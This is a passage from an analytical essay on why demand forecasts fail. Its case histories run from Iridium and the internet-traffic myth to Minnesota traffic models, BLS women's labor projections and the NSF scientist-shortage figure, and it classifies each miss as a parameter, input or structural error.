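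Commercial service began in October 1983 and, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless, reached a million subscribers in less than four years. By June 2000 it had 97 million, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, or 108 times the forecast. McCaw, who had found AT&T's low number intriguing, built a large cellular company, which AT&T bought in 1994.

AT&T soon raised its low forecast. *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000) cites a 1985 article in which the company expected up to 30 million American subscribers by 2000. The country had about 200,000 at the time. Two years of actual sales had cut AT&T's error from a factor of 108 to about three. By 1995 some analysts were forecasting more than 100 million.

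Part of the growth came from falling prices. Dividing Coffman and Odlyzko's revenue figures by their subscriber figures gives roughly $150 a month per subscriber in 1985 and $42 in 2000. The rest is harder to quantify. Telephones had always been installed in a house, an office or a car, and people came to carry their own. They also accepted poor sound and dropped calls in exchange for mobility, although telephone company planners had long assumed that customers would want a richer signal.

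### Iridium

Motorola's engineers conceived Iridium in 1987, when mobile phones worked only in a few large cities. They planned a phone that would work anywhere on Earth through satellites about 450 miles up. Motorola announced the project in 1990 at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion. Iridium projected 1.4 million subscribers in its first year and calculated that 700,000 would make it profitable.

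Iridium based its plans on extensive market research, according to MacCormack and Herman's account. Its staff screened 200,000 people, interviewed 25,000 of them in 42 countries, and surveyed 3,000 corporations with remote operations. Because each satellite was overhead for only a few minutes, the company needed 66 of them in orbit to offer global service, so it had to spend most of the money before it had any customers. The cost rose to about $5 billion.

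Iridium began service in November 1998. The handset cost $3,000, calls cost $3 a minute or more, and the satellite connection failed inside buildings. The company had 3,000 subscribers at the end of the year. By the spring it had 10,294, according to Computerworld's *Iridium woes cast a shadow over satellite services* (1999), although it had promised its lenders 100,000 by then. It filed for bankruptcy in August 1999 and ended the year with 55,000 subscribers. The US National Science Foundation reports that the original investors got back less than 1 percent of their money. A new company bought the satellites and other assets for $25 million, according to NYU Stern's *Iridium* (2002), and kept the service going with the help of a government contract.

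Edward Staiano, Iridium's chief executive, admitted in 1997 that the company had underestimated the growth of cellular networks. Iridium sold satellite phone service to people out of reach of a cell tower, so like the owners of the gas import terminals, it depended on the difference between two large numbers. If towers spread from 60 to 95 of every 100 places where business travelers need a phone, Iridium's market shrinks from 40 places to 5. Its forecast was far too high because of the same cellular growth that AT&T had greatly underestimated in its own mobile forecast.

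Iridium could have foreseen the growth of cellular service before it launched its first satellites in May 1997, since analysts had raised their cellular forecasts two years earlier. It redesigned its phone to also work on cellular networks, but kept its high expectations. When service began, its finance chief still predicted 600,000 subscribers by the end of 1999. In October 1997, analysts at CIBC Oppenheimer had estimated that Iridium would sign up between 20,000 and 180,000 subscribers in its first twelve months, which was about right. Merrill Lynch's analysts expected 4.1 million by 2002.

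Some of the shortfall came from poor execution rather than cellular competition. The handsets arrived months late, and Sprint, a partner in the venture, had not trained its sales force in time for the launch. Fixing these problems might have won more customers, but Iridium needed ten times as many as it had.

### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

*The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al.), published by the US Commerce Department in April 1998, stated as fact that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. The Associated Press passed this on to newspapers as the government's finding. Later in the report, the figure is attributed to UUNET, one of the largest long-distance carriers of internet traffic.

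Odlyzko (2010), in *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traced the claim about internet traffic one step further, to a white paper by the software company Inktomi that credited Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. The white paper is no longer online, although Odlyzko kept a copy. In a follow-up message, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, an executive at UUNET's parent company, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own lines, but reporters and investors thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a conference in 1998, an industry veteran asked Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity without either of them noticing. The same distinction applies to current spending on AI computing, where installed capacity does not measure use.

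Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the actual traffic. The last column in the table is a simple calculation of what the lines would have carried if the popular claim had held after 1996. (A terabyte is a trillion bytes.)

| December | Traffic on US internet backbones, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
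| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Internet traffic doubled about once a year before 1995 and after 1996. In 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web, it grew 92-fold, doubling every 112 days on average. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was nearly true in those two years, but people kept repeating it after growth slowed.

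The figures up to 1994 are precise because the government funded the main backbone and measured its traffic. For 1997, Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate traffic in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). Public exchange points, where companies hand traffic to each other, were carrying about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30 percent of all traffic, which gives a total of 4,000 terabytes a month. As a check, they multiplied 20 million home accounts by 25 hours online a month and by an average download rate of roughly 5,000 bits per second while connected. This came to about 1,000 terabytes, and they assumed that offices generated at least as much. The 30 percent figure is a weak point, but it affects the estimated level of traffic much more than the growth rate, because a constant share cancels out when one year's traffic is divided by another's.

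Their paper appeared in October 1998. Two years later James Crowe, the head of Level 3, a company that built fiber-optic networks, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months. He argued from this that the supply of fiber could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. Simple arithmetic would have ruled out that growth rate. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, every American internet user would have been receiving about 5 million bits per second around the clock. Most were connecting through modems that could manage 28,000 at best, usually for less than an hour a day.

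Many people in the industry also believed that users would fill any new line at once. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, it announced that usage of the new line had been brisk, but its own daily statistics show that traffic rose by less than a third.

In 2000 investors realized that the fiber capacity in place and under construction far exceeded traffic. The crash that followed left unused fiber in the ground and bankrupted many companies. Like the utilities that backed the WPPSS plants, these companies had built for demand that did not arrive in time. Coffman and Odlyzko thought in 2001 that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually, but companies with debts to pay could not wait that long.

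Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, based on replies from people who ran networks in those years, found that veterans at large companies had stopped believing the claim about traffic growth by the late 1990s but did not say so publicly. Some did not want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity feared that reporting slower growth would make people think the company was losing market share. The claim also helped anyone who wanted a bigger budget.

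AT&T's internet division told customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, apparently unaware that two of the company's researchers had found it was only doubling. When one of them, Odlyzko, corrected the division's staff at the end of 2000, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the correction meant that its market share was rising, but the staff lost a good argument for more money.

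### Sorting the misses

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturephone | A major new service | A few hundred users | Far too high | Structural surprise |
| US mobile phones in 2000 | 900,000 | 97 million | 108 times too low | Mixed |
| Iridium | 1.4 million subscribers in the first year | 55,000 after about a year | 25 times too high | Mixed |
| Internet traffic | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Over 1,000 times too high by 2000 | Parameter error |

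Forecasts of internet traffic are the clearest case of a parameter error. Forecasters were right that traffic would grow exponentially throughout the decade, but they used the wrong growth rate, and by 1998 they could have found a better one in public records. The spurt of 1995 and 1996 was a real structural change, and in December 1996 nobody could have been sure how long it would last. Imitation made the error worse, because Level 3 and the Commerce Department repeated a number that neither had measured and so appeared to confirm it. A fast-adapting method, like those that would have helped Britain's productivity forecasters, would have adopted the wrong rate at the end of 1996 and dropped it about a year later.

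The error in the mobile phone forecast was only partly structural. A planner could have included lower prices in a model and estimated, however badly, how customers would respond. But no formula based on telephones in houses, offices and cars had a term for people carrying their own. Iridium's prospects depended on the growth of cellular networks, which was outside the company's plan. In 1990 it was reasonable to misjudge that growth, since nearly everyone did. By 1997 better figures were available, and Iridium's managers largely failed to use them.

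Of these cases, Picturephone fits the definition of a structural surprise least well, because nothing changed. AT&T's planners expected people to pay for a fuller sense of the other person, as they had when the telephone replaced the telegraph, but that change in behavior did not come. Picturephone still counts as a structural surprise because, in the planners' model, a picture could only add value. A lower coefficient would have reduced the forecast, but the model still could not have represented customers who would rather not be seen.

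Some telecommunications forecasts were fairly accurate. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60 percent a year between 1965 and 1970, and at that rate the country would have had 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters around 1970 expected growth to slow to between 25 and 30 percent a year. Coffman and Odlyzko find that data traffic grew at about that rate from the 1970s through most of the 1990s. They conclude that it is hard to predict which services people will adopt, but that adopted services often grow at a steady rate for a long time.

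## Case histories from transport

Transport planners can misjudge demand, as utilities and telephone companies do, but they also need the public to accept the project. A freeway or an airport affects many people who will never use it, and those people may stop the project even when its demand forecast is sound. The British geographer Peter Hall examined five failed or troubled projects and two near misses in *Great Planning Disasters* (1982), with chapters on London's motorways, its third airport and the supersonic airliner Concorde.

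Hall distinguished three kinds of uncertainty: about the outside world, such as future incomes or fuel prices; about what other organizations will decide; and about what the public will value. The distinction comes from the Strategic Choice Approach, a planning method that British researchers developed in the 1960s. According to i2Insights' *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies* (2023), planners can reduce uncertainty about evidence by investigating further, and uncertainty about related decisions by working with more organizations, but uncertainty about values needs a political answer.

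### Urban freeways and a change in values

In 1956 the US Congress agreed to pay 90 percent of the cost of a national network of interstate highways. Engineers routed many of them straight through cities, often through parks and poor neighborhoods because the land there was cheap. Residents organized against the highways. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors opposed seven of the city's ten planned freeways. In 1970 Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts halted most new highway construction around Boston, and he later canceled a ring road through its inner neighborhoods.

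London's motorway plans of the 1960s also failed. According to *The Power of Plans*, the introduction to an issue of the journal Built Environment, both main parties and a wide range of public opinion favored them early in the decade, but by 1973, when London's government abandoned them, hardly anyone did. The introduction gives inadequate demand forecasts and a new willingness to invest in public transport as partial causes, and a widespread change in public values as almost certainly the main one. Hall wrote of "a profound shift of mood". New York went through a similar change, and Robert Moses, the official who had built many of its highways, went from hero in the 1930s to villain by the 1960s.

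The planners' models estimated how many vehicles a road would carry and how much time drivers would save, but had no term for how strongly residents would object to losing homes and parks. The revolts were therefore structural surprises. Rerunning a traffic model with true inputs cannot detect this kind of failure, because a road that was never built has no traffic to compare with the forecast.

People may also have turned against freeways because they learned what freeways were like, rather than because their values changed. The Westway, an elevated motorway that passes close to bedroom windows in west London, opened in 1970 and showed Londoners what the rest of the plan would look like. If that turned opinion, planners could have discovered the objections earlier by consulting people who lived along the first routes.

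### Concorde and other people's rules

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound. Airlines took options on more than 70, but only British Airways and Air France added any to their fleets, 14 in all.

Britain and France paid for Concorde, but other countries controlled whether it could fly over their land at full speed. An aircraft traveling faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, and other countries also restricted it. Concorde could therefore use its speed only over the sea. Over land it flew about as fast as an ordinary jet while burning far more fuel per passenger, which ruled out most of the world's busy routes.

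Regulators' concern about sonic booms was easy to foresee. In 1964 the American government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, causing around eight booms a day. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971.

The noise rules were only part of Concorde's trouble. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, before the American ban on supersonic flight over land and the rise in oil prices later that year. The aircraft was expensive to run and carried only about 100 passengers. Rules can also change back. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

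### London's third airport and the outside world

People in London complained about aircraft noise well before the government looked for a third airport. In 1958, according to *Aviation proposals for airport Thames Estuary 1945 2012* (2013), the member of Parliament Richard Harris said it was becoming intolerable for about a million people. The government chose Stansted, northeast of the city, in 1967. After an outcry, it appointed the Roskill Commission to reconsider where the airport should go and when London would need it. In December 1970 the commission recommended Cublington, in rural Buckinghamshire. Four months later Edward Heath's government chose Maplin Sands instead, where it would have to reclaim land from the Thames Estuary. The historian Duncan Needham writes that it did so for political reasons, against the advice of both the Treasury and the commission.

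The need for a new airport depended on two things that were changing in the outside world. One was the number of passengers, and the other was the size of aircraft:

flights = passengers ÷ passengers per flight

The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 and could seat more than twice as many people as earlier jets, so airlines could carry many more passengers without using more runways. To serve 40 million passengers a year, airports must handle 500,000 flights if each aircraft carries 80 people, but only 250,000 if each carries 160.

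In May 1973 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority still saw no conflict with the Roskill Commission's judgment that southeast England would need new airport capacity in the early 1980s, although it stressed the margins of error (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1973). Fourteen months later Peter Shore, trade secretary in a new Labour government, canceled the planned airport at Maplin. He told Parliament that the passenger forecasts were now significantly lower and that London's four existing airports needed no more main runways before 1990 (Hansard, 1974). New aircraft would also be much quieter than the commission had expected, and Maplin would cost about £650 million, nearly twice as much as the next most expensive alternative. Needham adds that the oil shock had raised fuel costs and that the government needed to cut spending.

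Politics also played a part. One Labour member said the cancellation kept an election pledge, and Heath complained that Maplin's staff had heard they would be stood down before the review was finished. Michael Heseltine, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that a day earlier the chairman of the British Airports Authority had said it was impossible to forecast traffic with confidence. That was an argument against canceling Maplin because of a new forecast, but the original decision to build it had also relied on a forecast.

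The part of the review about runways proved right. Shore expected Heathrow to need room for 38 million passengers a year and Gatwick for 16 million, with or without Maplin. By 1990 the airports were handling about 43 million and 21 million without a new main runway. Official plans later returned to the sites near existing airports. According to the Airports Commission's *Interim report*, a 2003 government paper backed a second runway at Stansted and then a third at Heathrow. Neither runway has opened.

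A planner could have varied the inputs for fuel prices and passenger numbers. But larger, quieter aircraft changed how many runways a given number of passengers required and how much noise flying them caused. A forecaster who had treated those relationships as fixed would have faced a structural surprise even with the right passenger figure.

### Minnesota's traffic forecasts

A planner is more likely to face a road that opens and misses its traffic forecast than a canceled project. In *Post-Construction Evaluation of Forecast Accuracy*, Parthasarathi and Levinson (2009) compared old forecasts for the Minneapolis–St. Paul area with later traffic counts. They used 108 project reports covering 5,158 road segments and found counts for 2,984 of those segments. For each segment with a count, they divided the forecast by the actual traffic, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low.

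The forecast for the busiest segment in each project was too low in 65 percent of cases, too high in 27 percent, and within 5 percent of the count in the rest. The imbalance was smaller across all segments, where 56 percent of forecasts were too low. When Parthasarathi and Levinson averaged the ratios within each project, forecasts were too low for 48 percent of projects and too high for another 48 percent.

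The 65 percent figure overstates the problem, because the two researchers selected the busiest segments by their actual traffic. Suppose forecasters expect 50,000 vehicles a day on each of two roads, and one carries 60,000 and the other 40,000. The forecasts are right on average, but the forecast for the busier road is too low. Other evidence from the study does not depend on that choice. Freeways as a group had an average ratio of 0.95, a modest underestimate. In a statistical model of 1,275 main-road segments, each extra year of forecast horizon lowered the ratio by 0.034. An earlier state check of forecasts made in 1961–64 for 1980 also found that 61.5 percent of 273 road segments carried more traffic than forecast.

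Population forecasts did not cause the underestimates of traffic. In 1975 the regional planning agency, the Metropolitan Council, forecast 10 to 12 percent more residents than the area had in 1980, 1990 and 2000. Some modelers attribute the excess to the council's goal of 4 million people by 2000. Overestimating the population should have made the models overestimate traffic, so residents must have traveled much more than the models assumed.

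Parthasarathi and Levinson could not obtain the old model files, but the models' data on travel habits came from regional surveys, and forecasters typically assumed that habits would stay as they were in the latest survey. Forecasters using the 1970 model to predict travel in 1990 would most likely have assumed that people would travel as they had in 1970.

| Twin Cities travel surveys | 1970 | 1982 | 1990 | 2000 |
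|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the labor force | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.8% | 72.5% |
| People per household | 3.27 | 2.68 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Trips per household | 8.88 | 9.08 | 10.12 | 10.3 |
| Trips per person | 2.72 | 3.37 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| People per car | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Average trip to work, miles | 6.57 | 8.11 | 9.2 | 11.4 |

Trips per person rose by 43 percent between 1970 and 1990. One can divide this increase into two parts, because

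trips per person = trips per household ÷ people per household

Households shrank by 22 percent, so the same population formed 28 percent more households, and each household made 14 percent more trips. Smaller households account for nearly two thirds of the increase in trips. A modeler with a good forecast of the number of households could have captured that part without understanding why people traveled more. Each car also carried fewer people, which put about 16 percent more cars on the road for the same number of trips.

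Parthasarathi and Levinson think the models probably missed these changes, along with women's employment, longer trips to work and more workers per household. They also interviewed seven people who had developed or used the models. The interviewees most often blamed the models' inability to predict fundamental social change, and commonly cited women's employment, which labor forecasters also underestimated. They mentioned car ownership and the internet too, neither of which appears in the survey figures. An official summary, the Local Road Research Board's *Post-Construction Evaluation of Traffic Forecast Accuracy*, adds new attractions such as the Mall of America. The interviewees may have preferred to blame society for the models' errors, but they also criticized the models' data and treatment of where people travel. Most thought political pressure was not a major influence.

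The study cannot show how much each change contributed. Combining 1970 habits with the inflated population figure for 1990 would have given roughly a third fewer car trips than people made, assuming every trip was by car. Yet the freeway forecasts missed by only 5 percent on average. Forecasters seem to have adjusted the model's results to local traffic counts, and those working in the 1980s had newer surveys, which probably removed much of the error.

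Some of the remaining error came from planned roads that were not completed. The 1976 regional plan included Interstate 335, a short freeway in Minneapolis, among the roads to complete by 1990, but the state dropped it in 1979. Another corridor on the list still had a gap when the study came out. Drivers whom the model had assigned to those roads used others, so a separate decision made the forecasts for the other roads wrong. This is an example of Hall's second kind of uncertainty.

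New roads also attract traffic that would not otherwise exist. Parthasarathi and Levinson cite a review by Phil Goodwin of 151 British road projects, which carried on average 10.4 percent more traffic than forecast a year after they opened. Traffic was also 16.4 percent above forecast on 85 of the older routes the projects were meant to relieve, so the extra traffic on the new roads did not come only from drivers switching routes. In Minnesota, too, forecasts were lower relative to actual traffic for new roads than for existing ones. The models did not properly account for how drivers respond to roads, so they would have underestimated traffic even if women's employment and household size had stayed the same.

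The Minnesota study covers only one metropolitan area, so an audit of 1,291 road projects is a better guide to the typical error in traffic forecasts. The Minnesota study is more useful for seeing how fixed assumptions about daily life can become outdated.

### When driving per person stopped growing

Traffic forecasts have also been too high. Parthasarathi and Levinson describe a check of 78 American interstate segments, on which forecasts from 1968 and 1972 overestimated traffic in 1975 by 24 and 21 percent. The oil embargo began after these forecasts were made and before 1975. In another check, of 31 British transport studies, forecasters overestimated road trips by an average of 41 percent over ten years.

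A longer-lasting overestimate began in the 2000s. Americans had driven more miles per person in almost every year since the Second World War, but the figure leveled off at about 10,100 miles a year around 2005 and fell to about 9,500 by 2013. The US Department of Transportation kept projecting growth in total traffic of well over 1 percent a year until 2014, when it cut its projection to around 1 percent.

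Britain's Department of Transport forecast in 1989 that road traffic would grow by between 83 and 142 percent from 1988 to 2025. By 2024 it had grown by less than 50 percent. The average person in England drove fewer miles in 2019 than in 2002. Later official forecasts started from the lower level that traffic had reached, but for years they showed growth returning to about its old rate. In 2018 the department instead published a set of scenarios, with growth in England and Wales ranging from 17 to 51 percent by 2050.

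The timing partly supports an explanation based on incomes and fuel prices. The American recession began in December 2007, too late to have started the plateau, but gasoline prices had been rising since 2002 and passed $4 a gallon in mid-2008. High unemployment then held driving down. Driving per person rose again when gasoline became much cheaper in late 2014 and more people had jobs. If the plateau had come entirely from new habits, cheaper fuel should have made little difference.

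Prices and incomes do not explain why driving never returned to its earlier growth rate. By 2019 gasoline was cheap and unemployment was very low, yet Americans drove about 2 percent fewer miles per person than in 2005. If driving had kept growing at the rate of the 25 years before 2005, they would have driven over 20 percent more.

The decline in licensing among young people, a popular explanation for why driving leveled off, cannot explain the timing on its own because it began two decades earlier. Nearly half of American 16-year-olds had a driver's license in the early 1980s, and only about a quarter did by 2014. Some young people also put off learning to drive and buying a car until they had steady jobs and children, which lowers driving only temporarily.

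Saturation better explains the lost growth. By 2000 most women who wanted jobs had them, most adults could drive, and the country had about as many cars as drivers. Those increases had raised driving for decades but could not continue, just as the spread of air conditioning in the Sacramento valley could not. An early sign appeared in the Minnesota surveys, where trips per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year between 1970 and 1990 but by only 0.7 percent a year in the 1990s. The Twin Cities forecasts were too low because the models left out social changes, while national forecasts were too high because forecasters extrapolated the growth that similar changes had produced.

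The miss had several causes. Wrong assumptions about incomes and fuel prices were input errors. Part of the slowdown was a parameter error, because by 2000 a careful forecaster could have found evidence that growth was weakening. Young people's new habits come closer to a structural surprise, but they probably explain only a small part of the gap. Total driving in the United States later recovered and reached a record in 2024, but Americans still drove about 5 percent fewer miles per person that year than in 2005.

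### Remote work and empty trains

Hall's book has a chapter on BART, the rapid transit system around San Francisco Bay. In the mid-1970s BART carried only about half the passengers its planners had forecast. By 2016 it carried more than 400,000 passengers on an average weekday, and crowding had become its main problem. Its managers ordered more cars and planned a new signal system to run 30 trains an hour under the bay instead of 23.

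The Covid-19 pandemic closed offices in March 2020, and many office workers never returned to commuting five days a week. According to the US Census Bureau, 5.7 percent of American workers usually worked at home in 2019 and 13.3 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure understates the change, because the bureau counts someone who travels to the office three days a week as a commuter.

Transit planners typically calculate work trips in two steps:

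work trips = number of workers × trips per worker

Suppose 100 people used to take the train to work five days a week. Now 20 of them stay at home, 50 travel on three days and 30 still travel on five. They make 300 round trips a week instead of 500, a fall of 40 percent, although all 100 have kept their jobs and addresses. Rerunning the old model with the correct number of workers would not reduce this error. Several of the Minnesota modelers had complained that their model gave too much weight to commuting.

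In 2025 BART's weekday ridership was still less than half its 2019 level, while the New York subway carried about 1.3 billion passengers, roughly three quarters of the 1.7 billion it carried in 2019. New Yorkers use the subway for all kinds of trips, and a larger share of them returned than of the Bay Area's office commuters. BART's weekend ridership recovered much further than its weekday ridership. Fear of crime and a decline in downtown shopping may also have kept passengers away, but they cannot easily explain these differences.

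The loss was especially serious for BART because fares had paid for about two thirds of its operating costs. BART had to maintain its tracks and stations and run regular service whether or not the trains were full, so its costs fell much less than its income. In 2025 it projected deficits of $350 million to $400 million a year from the fiscal year that began in July 2026.

The engineer Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973, and enthusiasts predicted for decades that it would empty offices. Transit planners who ignored these predictions were right until 2020. By then many workers had fast internet connections and video calling, but few employers had tried remote work on a large scale. The pandemic forced them to, and many then let employees keep working remotely part of the time. A planner in 2015 could have run BART's ridership model with three commuting days a week instead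 of five, but would have had no evidence that the change was coming soon enough to justify building less.

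## Case histories from labor and workforce planning

Like the Minnesota traffic modelers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) missed the rise in women's employment, even though employment was its specialty. The BLS, the US Labor Department's statistical agency, has projected the size of the American labor force since the late 1950s. Since 1968 it has also regularly compared its old projections with what happened, which few forecasting agencies do.

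### Women's employment

The Bureau divides the population by age, sex and race, makes one multiplication for each group and adds up the results:

labor force = sum over all groups of (people in the group × the group's participation rate)

BLS analysts projected the labor force from Census Bureau population figures and their own projections of participation rates. The participation rate is the share of a group who have a job or are looking for one. The analysts extended each group's past trend to the target year and modified it where they saw a reason to. *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (Fullerton, 1982) compares the four projections they published for 1980 with the outcome.

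| Participation rate in 1980, percent | Projected in 1965 | Projected in 1970 | Projected in 1973 | Projected in 1976 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 20–24 | 52.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Women 25–34 | 40.3 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 |
| Women 35–44 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 65.2 |
| Women 45–54 | 59.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| All women | 41.9 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 50.9 |
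| All men | 80.3 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 76.8 |

In 1965 the Bureau projected a labor force of 100 million for 1980, but the actual figure was 107 million. The projection was too low by nearly 9 million women. It was also too high by 2 million men, mainly because the analysts did not foresee how many men would retire before 65.

Dividing Fullerton's labor force figures by the matching participation rates gives the population assumed in each projection, which makes it possible to recalculate the projection with actual figures. The 1965 analysts got the population of women aged 25 to 34 right, at 18.2 million, because all of these women were already alive. Their entire error for this group came from the participation rate, which they projected 25 percentage points too low. For women of all ages, using the true population would have removed only about a tenth of the error.

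In 1965, analysts expected 53 percent of women to work in their early twenties, 40 percent between 25 and 34, and 60 percent by their late forties. They assumed women would leave their jobs to raise children and return later. By 1980 that dip in employment had almost disappeared. The projection for women aged 45 to 54, most of whom had finished raising small children, was almost exactly right.

Extending each age group's trend could not reveal this change, because each age group contains different people every decade. In 1965, the records for women aged 25 to 34 covered women born before 1940. The women who would be that age in 1980 were then about 10 to 19, so most had no work history to extrapolate.

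According to Fullerton, the analysts of 1965 and 1970 considered paid work and child-rearing incompatible and expected more births than there were. Either assumption alone would have made the projections too low. Together they made the error larger, because women had fewer children than expected and mothers were more likely to keep working. Fullerton warns that cause and effect are hard to separate, because a woman with a good job may also decide to have fewer children.

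A change in what mothers of young children were willing and able to do is a structural surprise, and Fullerton doubts that anyone in 1965 would have believed a projected rise of more than 25 points. The later misses are harder to excuse. The 1973 analysts could see women's participation rising quickly but decided that it would slow down. Extending the recent growth of the labor force would have been more accurate than both the 1973 and the 1976 projections. In 1977 the forecasting company Data Resources projected a civilian participation rate of 62.4 percent for women aged 25 to 34, compared with the Bureau's 57.4 percent and an actual rate of 65.4 percent. By then a good part of the Bureau's error was parameter error.

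The Bureau adapted, and its 1981 projections, introduced in *New economic projections* (Kutscher, 1981), included a scenario with rapid growth in women's participation. Two years later, *The 1995 labor force* (Fullerton and Tschetter, 1983) raised the projection for 1995 by 3.8 million, to 131.4 million. The actual figure was 132.3 million.

Then the trend flattened, and the Bureau erred in the other direction. Fullerton (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS labor force projections to 2000*, checked five projections made between 1986 and 1994 and found that all five overestimated women's participation rate in 2000, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The 1988 projection of the total labor force was still only 0.2 percent too high, because a population projection that was 5.1 million too low offset the overestimated participation rates. The errors offset each other partly because the Bureau's reviewers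 had a separate estimate of the total, and analysts raised the rates to reach it.

### The baby boom and its end

The baby boom was a structural surprise in the Census Bureau's population figures. In the mid-1930s, American women were having just over two children each. Most demographers of the 1940s thought couples who had more babies during and after the war were catching up on delayed families, and expected the population to stop growing within a few decades, at well under 200 million. Instead, annual births rose from 2.6 million in 1940 to 4.3 million in 1957, and the population passed 200 million in 1967.

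Forecasters in the mid-1960s assumed that large families would last. Even the Census Bureau's lowest projection was based on women eventually having about 2.5 children each. The birth rate peaked at 3.8 children per woman in the late 1950s, fell below 2 in 1973, and reached about 1.7 in 1976.

The effect of the fall in births on a plan depended on the plan's horizon. Children start school at about six but are not counted in the labor force until sixteen. School boards therefore had little warning, and many that had been desperate for classrooms in the 1950s were closing schools in the 1970s. A labor forecaster looking ten years ahead could ignore births because every future worker was already alive. Children born after the 1965 projection for 1980 was made would also have been too young to count, but the fall in births still affected the result because it left more women free to take jobs.

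By the 1980s, the main source of error in the Bureau's projections was immigration. Its 1986 projection used a population figure for 2000 that was 5 million too low. Fullerton attributed the gap to immigration by elimination, since births could not matter over that horizon and the people who lived longer than expected were mostly past working age. Hispanic residents were 11 percent of the population aged 16 and over in 2000 but accounted for 38 percent of the error.

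### The missing scientists

The smaller generation born after the boom alarmed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. Peter House, who ran its policy research division, reasoned from the falling number of young people, as Mervis (1991) described in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. House assumed that 4 to 5 percent of them would continue to take science and engineering degrees. For the number the country would need, House used the number who had graduated in 1984–86, which was a record:

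shortfall = sum over all years of (yearly graduates in 1984–86 − projected graduates that year)

The projected shortfall was 675,000 graduates by 2006, or roughly 34,000 a year. The first published version, from April 1987, gave 692,000 by 2010, according to *NSF Review* (Wells 1992), the General Accounting Office's testimony to Congress. Later uses kept the 675,000 figure, but the end date varied between 2000 and 2010.

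The formula doesn't include employer demand, so it counts any year with fewer graduates than the record as a shortage, even if employers don't want to hire more. It also leaves out wages, which would rise in a real shortage and attract students and people trained in other fields.

People seeking money for science found the number useful. House worked closely with the foundation's director, Erich Bloch, who was trying to double its budget. House and a colleague later wrote that the shortfall argument had helped justify the increase. Congress cited the figure in a 1990 law on science education. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, used an earlier estimate of almost 400,000 by 2000 to call for a federal program of 3,000 fellowships.

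In April 1992 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the study. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reported that expert witnesses called it "seriously flawed" and that many fields by then had a surplus. House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never a forecast. The foundation had given the subcommittee the names of nine reviewers. When Wells and other auditors contacted them, eight said they had not formally reviewed the study and the ninth could not remember. Richard Ellis, of the American Association of Engineering Societies, testified that many experts had presumed the study was worthless. Like the network veterans who doubted the claims about internet traffic, they mostly did not challenge the number as it spread.

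The end of the Cold War made the forecast look worse. Between 1987 and 1996 the United States lost about 2.5 million defense-related jobs, 1.5 million of them in private companies. *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1993), by the federal Ad Hoc Working Group on the Supply of SEM (science, engineering and mathematics) Professionals, noted that no one would have predicted such changes a few years earlier. The report found a weak market for new graduates, though scientists and engineers were still much less likely to be unemployed than other workers.

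The defense cuts would have been a structural surprise to a forecaster with a proper model of demand, but they do not excuse House, who had no such model. Even if the Soviet Union had survived, the formula would have contained no evidence that employers wanted 675,000 more graduates. Statisticians and labor economists were criticizing it for this in 1991.

The mistaken forecast hurt students. Many who entered graduate school expecting plenty of jobs were badly disappointed, according to the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000). Its committee advised the National Science Foundation to stop issuing official forecasts and to avoid "gap" models, which leave out how people respond to a shortage. Allan Bromley, President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, had also seen a risk that students would crowd into fields with predicted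 shortages and so create the next surplus.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

In the early 1960s, the fear was that there would be too few jobs. American unemployment stayed above 5 percent from 1958 to 1964, and President Kennedy called maintaining full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. In March 1964, a group of academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery would produce almost unlimited goods with ever less human labor, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income.

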